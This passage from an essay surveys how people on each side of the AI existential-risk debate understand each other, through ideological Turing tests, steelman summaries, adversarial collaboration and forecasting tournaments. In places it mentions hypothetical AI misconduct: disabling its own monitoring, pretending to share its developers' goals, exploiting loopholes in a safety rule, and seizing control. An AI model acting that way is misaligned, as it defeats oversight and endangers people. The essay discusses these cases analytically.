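Feelings toward people on the other side changed less reliably. Students who wrote the opposite case felt 0.45 standard deviations warmer, but this effect was no longer detectable at the follow-up. Students who debated the opposite case felt 0.26 standard deviations warmer at first and 0.37 at the follow-up, which the researchers see as a sign that debate makes the benefit last. But at the follow-up these students did not clearly differ from those who had debated for their own side, so the warmth may come from talking with an opponent. The comparison between debating and writing is weaker still, because the researchers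 did not randomly assign students to one or the other.

Students whom the judges found authentic did not change their views more than other students did, so passing the test and changing one's mind are separate results. Changing one's mind is also no sign of greater accuracy, because the students who shifted most were those the researchers had told to argue the opposite side, whether or not that side was right. This weakens Caplan's suggestion that a position is more likely to be correct if people who can explain it come to agree with it, since practice in explaining it may have changed their minds.

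### Language models as impostors

*Political Plasticity* (2026) compared how often language models answered "yes" to the same questions when told to answer as a person of the left and as a person of the right. A large gap shows that the instruction changed the answers, but a model could produce one by exaggerating both sides. Testing whether conservatives would accept the imitation requires conservative judges. No one appears to have run such a test with models posing as AI risk skeptics or as people concerned about AI risk.

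Using a model as the judge would not solve the problem. In the party study, GPT-4 also judged 48 of the statements, and it labeled too many of them real, even more than the human readers did.

### Attempts on AI risk

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, has come closest to trying the test on AI risk. To prepare for a July 2024 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he recorded an episode in which he argued Hanson's position against David Xu, who shares Shapira's view. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his own estimate of the chance of doom at around 50% and Hanson's at below 1%.

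Everyone knew that Shapira was pretending to hold Hanson's view, so the exercise was not blind. No one who really held that view answered the same questions, so there was no baseline, and no one from Hanson's side judged the answers. Xu could find out whether Shapira had a reply to each objection but was in a poor position to tell whether Hanson would have given the same reply.

After the real debate, Shapira says in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that the exercise "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real Robin's answers", even though he had read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom. He says that most of his guests have a few beliefs on the subject, while Hanson has a lattice of connected ones. Comparing predicted answers with real ones is a demanding check that can be applied to one person's views, although here Shapira was the only judge.

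Hanson's views show why general knowledge of a camp may not be enough to pass the test. According to Shapira, Hanson thinks human-level AI could take a hundred years, because he goes by how quickly machines take over human jobs. But he also expects something to cut the time the economy takes to double from 15 years to two months. An impostor who knew only that Hanson was a skeptic might conclude that he expects slow change in general, and would probably get a question about explosive growth wrong.

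No properly blinded ideological Turing test on AI risk appears to exist. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the two sides summarized each other's views, which is a different exercise. It is therefore unclear whether skeptics and concerned people misstate each other's views because they don't know them or because they don't try to state them fairly. If both groups did well when offered a prize for it, as the Democrats and Republicans did, teaching them the other side's arguments would not help much.

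### Where the test can mislead

An impostor can pass by mimicry. In 1978 Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, joined the Ku Klux Klan by posing as a white supremacist on the telephone. Passing shows that someone knows what the other side expects to hear, as Stallworth clearly did, but it need not show that they can reason from the other side's premises. A writer concerned about AI risk could repeat LeCun's claim that intelligence does not bring a drive for control without knowing what he would conclude if an AI system switched off its own monitoring during an experiment. Questions about unfamiliar cases, as in Caplan's chat room, make mimicry harder, while short statements make it easier. One reader who tried an online version of the party test recognized a real text because it rambled and contained a local anecdote, and an impostor could copy both features without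 learning anything about politics.

The test also works badly when a camp is too divided to have a single view. AI risk skeptics agree that catastrophe is unlikely, but often on little else. LeCun's case rests on the role of designers and on gradual progress, while Hanson's rests on economic trends. A judge who agrees with one of them may mistake a sincere statement of the other's argument for a fake. Judges then accept fewer real texts, and impostors can match that lower rate without understanding any of the camp's views. Something like this may explain the non-vegans' lukewarm ratings, since non-vegans need not share anything except not being vegan. Organizers could instead test a narrower view, such as "catastrophe is unlikely because progress will be gradual enough for safeguards to keep up", and recruit only writers and judges who hold it.

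Holders can also reject an accurate summary. Suppose a skeptic argues that safeguards will keep up because progress will be gradual, and a critic's summary adds, "If progress were sudden, this argument would give no reason to expect safeguards to keep up." The addition is correct, but the skeptic may reject it because it sounds like a concession or because an opponent wrote it. An organizer could test for the second reason by telling some skeptics that an ally wrote the sentence and others that an opponent did. If skeptics accept it only when they think an ally wrote it, they are objecting to the author. If they reject it either way, the critic has probably misjudged what skeptics would say about their own argument, despite being right about what it depends on.

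## Summaries of each side written for the other

Most people who follow the AI risk debate know the other side only from what they read, and several authors have summarized their own side's case for readers in the other camp.

A summary of the case for AI risk should divide the argument into premises that a skeptic can deny one at a time. It should name the strongest objections, because a reader who has one in mind will otherwise assume that the author has never heard it. People on the author's own side should also accept the summary as accurate, because otherwise a reader who refutes it hasn't refuted what they believe.

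Stating each premise separately matters because the core argument needs all of them. Suppose a summary has three premises and a concerned reader gives each a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A skeptic who gives the first two premises the same probabilities but the third only 5% gets about 3%. The two readers disagree only about the third premise, but they may never notice this if the summary runs the premises together. The calculation covers only one route to catastrophe, so either reader's total probability of catastrophe could be higher.

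### Premises a skeptic can deny

The clearest set of premises comes from someone who was looking for holes in them. Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces the case for existential risk ("x-risk") to three claims:

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be "goal-directed".
2. The outcomes such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
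3. Systems with bad goals would be able to take control of the future from humans, either rapidly or by slowly gathering power.

*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* finds all three likely and says that a change of mind about any of them would change the overall assessment.

Grace responds to the first claim by arguing that "goal-directed" covers very different systems. A utility maximizer always does whatever best serves one measure of success, so it has a reason to control anything that might help, which makes almost any goal dangerous. A thermostat also pushes toward a goal, but harmlessly. She imagines a system between these two, a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules and never looks for strange new ways to do it. Buyers may prefer this kind of intermediate system, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's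 success in unforeseen ways.

Against the second claim, Grace argues that an AI system's goals need only be close enough to human ones. Yudkowsky had warned that leaving a single value, such as boredom, out of an AI's goals could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving out the nose ruins a face too, but systems that learn from examples of faces almost never do so. She concedes that her reply fails if training can produce a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals.

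For each objection, Grace also describes what the world might look like if the objection were right, which gives both camps something to watch for. If the first one is right, companies that want AI systems without goals can easily make them, and training never produces a goal-seeking system unexpectedly. Most demand in that world is for systems like the text and image generators of 2022. Companies have since turned to agents, which carry out tasks on their own. This is some evidence against the world she describes, although companies built those agents on purpose.

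Grace wrote her post as a step toward a set of reference pages, which AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) summarizes. Each argument has two to four numbered premises. The core argument appears as "competent non-aligned agents", but other arguments don't depend on AI having goals of its own. For example, AI might speed up events until people can no longer make meaningful choices, or it might let a small group impose a future that everyone else considers catastrophic. According to a footnote, the arguments often concern the same scenarios or evidence, so they are not ten independent reasons for worry.

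Almost none of the core argument's premises includes a date, so some skeptics could accept them all and still see no reason to slow down. In *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, for example, an AI researcher who sides with neither camp calls the risk "absolutely real" but far enough away that work on both capabilities and safety should continue.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares wrote for a much wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The journalist Sigal Samuel reviewed its case for Vox in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025). By her account, the book argues that companies grow AI systems instead of building them from parts they understand, that nobody knows how to steer the result, and that all efforts to build superintelligence must therefore stop. Soares told Samuel that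 his probability of doom was "above 95 percent", and he objected even to the word "risk". An argument with three uncertain steps reaches 95% only if the steps average more than 98%, so a modest doubt about any one of them is enough to defeat the book's conclusion. That doubt would not answer the many concerned people who think catastrophe is merely a serious possibility.

### Whose objections?

Yoshua Bengio is one of the most cited AI researchers and has often debated LeCun, whom he calls a friend. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) answers 13 objections, each under a heading that begins with words such as "For those who think". In his earlier *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he answers questions from an imagined skeptic. Bengio writes both sides in both texts, so the objections are only as strong as he makes them.

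None of Bengio's headings quite matches LeCun's claim that intelligence brings no drive for control. The closest is addressed to people who think advanced AI "will be kind to us", which is a different claim. Bengio comes closest to addressing LeCun's point about gradual progress when he doubts that lawmakers will get many chances to close the loopholes a superintelligence finds.

His answer to people who trust companies to build well-behaved systems is much more precise. A developer gives an AI system a main goal G and an approximate safety rule S, presumably in ordinary language. If the system can easily achieve G without violating any interpretation of S, everything works well. If it can't, it must look for a way to satisfy both, as a company's lawyers look for profitable ways to obey the letter of the law. It is likely to find a reading of S that permits what the developer meant to forbid.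 A skeptic can dispute a specific step in this argument, for instance by arguing that developers will find and close such gaps while the systems are still too weak to do much harm.

Elsewhere Bengio relies on the burden of proof. He says that many "no worry" arguments are intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning, and that the stakes are too high to dismiss the danger without very strong evidence. This is a fair answer to someone who says there is nothing to worry about, but it doesn't help much with a skeptic who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, already supports some precautions and wants to know the case for going further.

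Some critics compare concern about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies precautions no matter how unlikely that loss is. Bengio replies that the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, which is far from tiny, though he trusts such figures only "to some extent". AI Impacts expresses stronger doubt in its counterarguments, noting that no group of experts is known to have shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

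AI Impacts lists counterarguments under all ten arguments, but most are only a sentence or two long. It names people who have favored the arguments but no one who holds the objections, so a skeptic can't tell from the list whether an objection came from a serious critic or from AI Impacts itself.

### Acceptance by the author's own side

For eight of its ten arguments, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, names people who have discussed the argument favorably. Co-author Nathan Young gave an 80% chance that each person would have endorsed the argument when quoted, which is a guess about their views and not their approval. The list includes Robin Hanson, a skeptic, as favorable to an argument about destructive competition, based on a 2001 text. A person can think an argument has some force and still reject its conclusion. On the LessWrong version, one concerned commenter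 wrote that none of the ten was a very good explanation of their own concern.

Grace's version met a similar response. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already addresses her points or that they no longer apply if the argument is changed slightly. Grace had not claimed to have surveyed the literature, and she expected people could fill some of the gaps. But a skeptic who has carefully answered one version of the case will be frustrated to hear that the real case is slightly different.

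Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the website of their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They write that they want to engage with those critics, but "there is no standard argument to respond to". No summary can fix this by itself, because people have different reasons for concern. An author can at least say whose argument the summary presents and ask that person to check it.

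### A summary from the skeptical side

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". Two weeks earlier, Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others had published *AI 2027*, which describes rapid progress toward superintelligence, and readers began to treat the two texts as rivals. Many misunderstood the essay, so Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

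The guide restates their case that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when developers first create it. On this view, before a new capability affects society, companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organizations and laws often have to change. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, it can't remove them by improving its own design.

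The guide also corrects several misreadings. The essay compares AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Some readers became more sympathetic to the essay after they were disappointed by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor find this strange, because they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They also reject the label "AI skeptics", although they are clearly skeptical about existential catastrophe.

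The guide separates two arguments, which is useful for a concerned reader. The economic argument is that more capable AI will not overcome the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right goals. According to the guide, a reader can consistently accept one without the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their thesis as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. This makes it harder to see what a concerned reader would deny. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the reply from Alexander and his colleagues, identifies a likely point of disagreement. AI companies are skilled, lightly regulated users of AI, and they can put a new model to work on AI research immediately. If this leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep producing better AI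 systems, slow adoption in hospitals and factories may offer little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that outside bottlenecks would still apply, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. This is the main objection for many concerned readers, and it deserves more prominence than a footnote.

The authors report that people responsible for AI strategy in various industries already thought along similar lines. This is some evidence that their own side accepts the economic argument, but little evidence that other skeptics would accept the safety argument as theirs. LeCun, for one, puts more weight on how engineers design AI than on how slowly people adopt it.

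### Can a worldview be summarized?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that clearer writing would remove all the misunderstanding. They argue in the guide that a worldview combines assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods and predictions that reinforce one another. A reader who takes one statement out of that context will interpret it using assumptions from a different worldview.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there is no particular reason evolution on the African savanna would have given people the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed the point, because their essay counts people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. After reading the reply several times, they still found it hard to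 say where they and Alexander disagreed. They had similar trouble with requests to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they think such detailed scenarios make sense only within the other worldview.

Samuel makes a related argument in Vox, comparing the two accounts of AI to the drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck but never both at once. She trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against a counterargument. But she found each side compelling while reading it and struggled to consider both together, which she took as a sign that she was dealing with worldviews.

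Samuel's experience supports the guide's claim less than it seems to. She understood both accounts, like someone who sees the rabbit and then the duck, but had trouble deciding between them. Her remedy is to pick each story apart and examine its assumptions and values, and a summary that states its premises separately helps a reader do that.

The best reply to the guide is that people on both sides already argue about individual claims. Alexander and his colleagues, writing before the guide appeared, also call their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", but they contest six theses separately, beginning with how fast people adopt AI. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in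 2024, up from 11% the year before. A worldview may affect which figure someone quotes, but a better survey could show how many doctors use AI and for what. The two groups later wrote a joint statement.

A survey suggests that AI experts' beliefs about risk are only loosely linked. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned 111 experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. ("P(doom)" is a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) But believing that AGI is too far away to worry about correlated at only 0.33 with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated, where 1 would be a perfect match. Answers to single survey questions are noisy, so the true link may be stronger. Even so, many experts seem to combine beliefs from both clusters, and a summary that lets readers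 accept some premises and reject others would suit them.

### What readers found persuasive

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked roughly 28 machine-learning researchers to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety, which took about three and a half hours. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers, and gave the highest ratings to the first three posts of Jacob Steinhardt's series *More Is Different for AI*. They gave low ratings to pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith that people already worried about AI tend to admire. They often complained that the material was philosophical or speculative and lacked empirical evidence.

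One commenter noticed that some of the popular pieces said less about existential risk, so the researchers may have agreed more with texts that claimed less. The small differences are also unreliable. The top two pieces scored 5.7 and 5.4 for liking, and another commenter calculated that chance would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. Gates and Burns did not measure whether anyone's view of the risk changed.

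Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers about these arguments. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% said five to six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is a self-report, and a conversation, unlike a text, lets people raise their own objections.

AI Impacts tested its own arguments on about 570 Americans in four informal polls, which Young and his co-author describe in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024). Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the first poll, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments,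 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same.

Naming the objections, which makes a summary fairer, may therefore make it less persuasive. But the first poll was tiny, and the authors say they did no careful analysis or error checking. Respondents also rated the control text the third most compelling of the eleven texts they might see, which raises further doubts because it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The appeal to expert opinion, which people often use in public, did worst at raising estimates.

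Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None of the readings produced a statistically significant change in belief, but only 87 people continued past the reading, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

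Field suspects that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Most of the experts (63%) had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to preserve themselves and gain power. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who already worry about AI may also be more familiar with the term because they have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, which probably strengthens the correlation.

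### Whether readers could restate the argument

None of these studies tested whether readers could state the argument correctly afterwards. AI Impacts asked people if they understood what they had read, and Field asked experts how well they knew certain terms, but neither checked the answers.

A few written responses suggest that checking would be worthwhile. One person in the AI Impacts polls lowered their estimate from 26% to 0% and explained that most people feel AI is heading in a good direction, an explanation that addresses none of the ten arguments. Field asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and one answered that AGI will "develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". This expert may have been describing what the general public believes. If the expert meant that concerned researchers believe it, the expert has misread them,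 because the core argument does not require consciousness, as Bengio explains in his first reply.

Persuasion is a poor test of whether a reader has understood a summary. A skeptic who can state all three of Grace's claims and explain exactly why the second one fails has understood it, but the AI Impacts poll would group that person with people who had barely read the text, among the 65% whose views did not change. Someone who raised their estimate after reading about AI and music would count as persuaded.

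## Adversarial collaboration: the procedure and its record in science

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents decide together which objections to answer and when an answer is good enough, rather than leaving those decisions to one person who summarizes the dispute.

### Origins

In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had conflicting evidence on whether people become more committed to a goal, and perform better, if they help to set it. According to SIOP, a professional society of psychologists who study work, Erez thought that helping to set a goal made a difference, while Latham thought the difference was not substantial. They reviewed each other's studies and, with Edwin Locke as mediator, designed four experiments to resolve the discrepancy. The results appeared in 1988.

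In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says he did not know of that study when he named the method. He had already learned how hard it is to settle a dispute by experiment when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would explain why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she tested his theory this way.

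Before an experiment, a theorist has to reason forward from the theory, and it is hard to think of the extra assumption that would let the theory survive an unwelcome result. Once the result is known, the theorist can work backward from it, which is much easier. Kahneman calls this advantage the "15 IQ point benefit". It means someone can accept a test and later reject its outcome, both in good faith.

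### The steps

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol meant to limit this problem. The psychologist Cory Clark, in *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*, recommends an additional step at the start, which comes first in this combined version:

1. The opponents define the disagreement and each side's position until everyone accepts the wording.
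2. They choose an arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter settles disputes, keeps records and controls the data.
3. They design a first study together. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret results that went against it. The arbiter writes this down.
4. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
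5. They publish together, whatever the outcome. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion of limited length. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.

The first step resembles Rapoport's rule, since each side has to approve the description of its own view. Many researchers now also preregister their plans by filing them publicly before they collect data.

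Mellers arbitrated a dispute between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig about a famous puzzle. People read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is an error, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make it because Linda resembles a typical feminist. The error also appeared when researchers asked separate groups how many women like Linda fit each description. Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. He expected the error to vanish with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman expected it to remain.

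Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. In some versions they also made estimates for other categories, such as high school teachers. The table gives the average estimates.

| Experiment | Other categories | "Bank tellers" | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 (Hertwig's proposal) | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
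| 3 (Kahneman's proposal) | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman would have appeared to win if they had stopped after the first experiment. Hertwig then proposed removing the other category, and his prediction came true. Kahneman proposed adding several such categories, and the error returned. Neither had foreseen that these extra categories would matter so much. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error. Kahneman conceded that the experiments had found conditions in which people avoid it, but the two still disagreed about why.

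### What participants report

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark identified 18 projects and contacted all 87 people involved. Twenty-nine scholars from 13 projects replied, including three arbiters. The researchers sorted their answers about changes of belief and found that 10 people (about 34%) reported a change, 7 (24%) reported none and 12 (41%) said it was complicated.

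The survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so scholars could count toward the 34% without changing their own minds. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved toward them. Nobody said the results favored the opponent, and five people complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. The results may have been mixed, however. One arbiter of several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the evidence had not called for it because both sides had been exaggerating.

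The scholars mostly liked the experience. When asked about personal conflict, they most often reported none. Nobody rated the work below their other research, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again, though nine of them had reservations. But all 29 came from projects that ended in publication or were close to it. Isch and colleagues knew of one team that had abandoned its joint paper, and none of its members replied. Other failed projects may have left no public trace. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how likely a new collaboration is to succeed. Two of its three authors, Tetlock and Clark, also advocate the method.

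Kahneman expected few participants to change their minds. He valued the method because each side pushes for experiments that may embarrass the other, which exposes weaknesses that neither would have looked for in its own theory. Other scientists can then see whether an author is improving a theory or merely making excuses for it, even if the author can't. On AI risk, too, the people who learn most from a collaboration might be readers who haven't yet taken a side.

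### Agreement on the numbers, but not on their meaning

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, whether the two are about equally rigid, or whether people at both political extremes are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together scholars who had published in support of each position. A moderator from none of the camps analyzed the data.

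The adversaries began with 44 ways of measuring rigidity and discarded every one that anyone objected to, which left only how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it. The team then tested possible statements and sources on about 2,000 people to find a balanced set. One pair of statements was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting it, and rated it again.

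The two main studies had 2,455 and 3,726 participants. In the first, liberals moved toward the evidence by an average of 20.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, which included extra people from the political extremes, liberals moved by 14.7 points and conservatives by 12.8. Conservatism and extremism had tiny effects across both studies. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported conservatism went with 0.6 to 1.0 points less movement, and the same increase in extremism went with 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

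All the adversaries accepted these numbers. But they had chosen not to set a minimum effect size that would count as support for a theory, because they considered any cutoff arbitrary. So someone who believes conservatives are more rigid can cite the consistent direction of the difference, and someone who believes the groups are equal can cite its small size. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge both readings. The collaboration still narrowed the dispute, mostly to how large a difference has to be before it matters. Even an arbitrary threshold, if fixed in advance, would have made it harder for both camps to claim support.

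### A test that neither theory depends on

Requiring everyone to accept a measure can rule out the one a camp's theory mainly depends on. The team found only one measure of rigidity that no one rejected, and it warns that its results may not apply to the other 43 measures.

In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), the INTREPID consortium, a group of consciousness researchers, warns of a similar danger. Researchers who look for a test on which every theory makes a prediction may compromise by testing a peripheral prediction, such as the response of certain neurons, that reveals little about what the theories are meant to explain. A theory can fail such a test and survive almost unharmed, because its supporters can blame an extra assumption they needed to make the prediction.

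INTREPID runs several experiments, each testing the central claim of one theory. One tests the idea that what people consciously see changes only when they actively look or pay attention. It uses an illusion in which a moving pattern makes a stationary object disappear from awareness. Participants either move their eyes to where the object was or keep their eyes still while the display moves, so the same image reaches the eye in both conditions. The theory firmly predicts that the object will reappear sooner when people move their eyes. The two rival theories predict either the same result or no difference, but less firmly.

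The researchers record these confidences beforehand and use them to weight the results. Suppose one theorist gives a 95% probability to the object reappearing sooner, and a rival gives 60%. If the object does reappear sooner, the evidence favors the first theory by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favors the rival by 0.40/0.05, or 8 to 1. The experiment can therefore count much more strongly against the first theory than for it. Robinson and colleagues ask readers not to judge the collaboration until all the experiments are complete. The group formed in late 2020 and was still collecting data for this experiment when the plan appeared in December 2025.

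In the AI risk debate, a concerned researcher and a skeptic could easily agree on a compromise test, such as measuring how well next year's models write software. But a high score would give the skeptic no reason to change their mind if they believe engineers can control even very capable systems.

### Language models as assistants

Preparing an adversarial collaboration takes a lot of work, and language models may be able to do some of it. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used them in a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, June 2026). The models extracted each camp's claims, organized them to show where the camps disagreed, and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and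 the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities. People overestimated the minority's share, and overestimated it more when that group was also a minority where they lived.

After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses. This is a better outcome than Kahneman's experience would suggest, but the models may not be the reason. The study had no comparison group that worked without them, and the experimental results may have been unusually clear.

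### Amateur attempts and a proposal for AI risk

People outside universities have also tried adversarial collaboration. In 2019 Scott Alexander held a contest on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in which people who disagreed about a subject wrote about it together. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later wrote that coordinating was a lot of work, many teams dropped out, and a template might have helped. This is one person's impression, with no count of the dropouts, but it describes the kind of failure that the survey of scholars could not capture.

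The comment appeared under *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post by a self-described outsider who proposed pairing a leading AI safety researcher with someone who did not think the risk substantial. The writer found it hard to tell where the two sides disagreed and hoped that a joint text would make this clear. The writer also hoped it would "legitimise x-risk concerns". That is an awkward aim for a project that might find those concerns exaggerated, and a skeptic might reasonably hesitate to join because of it.

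The post warned that the collaboration could fail if the participants only wanted to prove each other wrong, or if both relied so heavily on thought experiments that no evidence could settle the matter. Commenters worried more about finding a skeptic who cared enough to do the work. One pointed out that no single person could speak for all skeptics, and suggested that others map the skeptics' published arguments without their help. This would be useful, but it would not be an adversarial collaboration, because the skeptics could not correct the map or help choose the test.

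### What AI risk lacks

When a result surprised Hertwig and Kahneman, they could give a revised questionnaire to new students. Nobody can rerun the arrival of superintelligence with one detail changed, and if the core argument is right, there may be no second chance after the first failure. The wait for an answer is also far longer. The dispute covers the rest of this century, so a skeptic who expects no catastrophe could not be fully vindicated until the century ends. The two sides also haven't agreed on how to measure the outcome, because people in the debate have different disasters in mind.

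Opponents can also collaborate through discussion, without the forecasts used in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with skeptics and concerned experts. Kahneman spent six or seven years writing a paper with Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They agreed on three conditions under which people should trust it, although neither man changed his overall view of it. But both had spent years studying how people make judgments, whereas people debating AI risk do not yet have a superintelligent system to observe.

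Some narrower questions about AI do meet the conditions. Pope and his critics, for example, could test whether mistakenly rewarding a few bad actions during training spoils a system's later behavior. They could agree beforehand on which actions to count as bad and repeat the experiment with different systems. A critic might still say that a more capable system would behave differently, and Pope might say that the mistakes in the experiment were unlike those developers make. So each would need to write down in advance how much a given result would change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

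## The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with skeptics and concerned experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Some participants were experts on these threats, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The organizers rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading one another.

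In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a lesser disaster, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views.

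Doubts about whether AI would advance seem to explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organizers asked the superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose to 1%, still well below the experts' figure.

Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, suggested another explanation in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2023). He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. He quoted Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and worried about AI more than most. McCluskey thought the organizers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and he did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. One opponent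 found it very mysterious how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning, and the problem came to seem solvable. He suspected that the same person had other doubts they never discussed.

By the time Alexander wrote this, the institute had finished a second study that tested his suggestion. Others had made related complaints earlier, including one participant who wrote in March 2023 that engagement had declined as the tournament went on.

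### Eight weeks on one question

The second study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls it an adversarial collaboration, but it was looser than the psychologists' version because the opponents didn't design the study or publish it together. The institute chose them, moderated their discussions, asked them to comment on its interpretation of their views, and then wrote the report.

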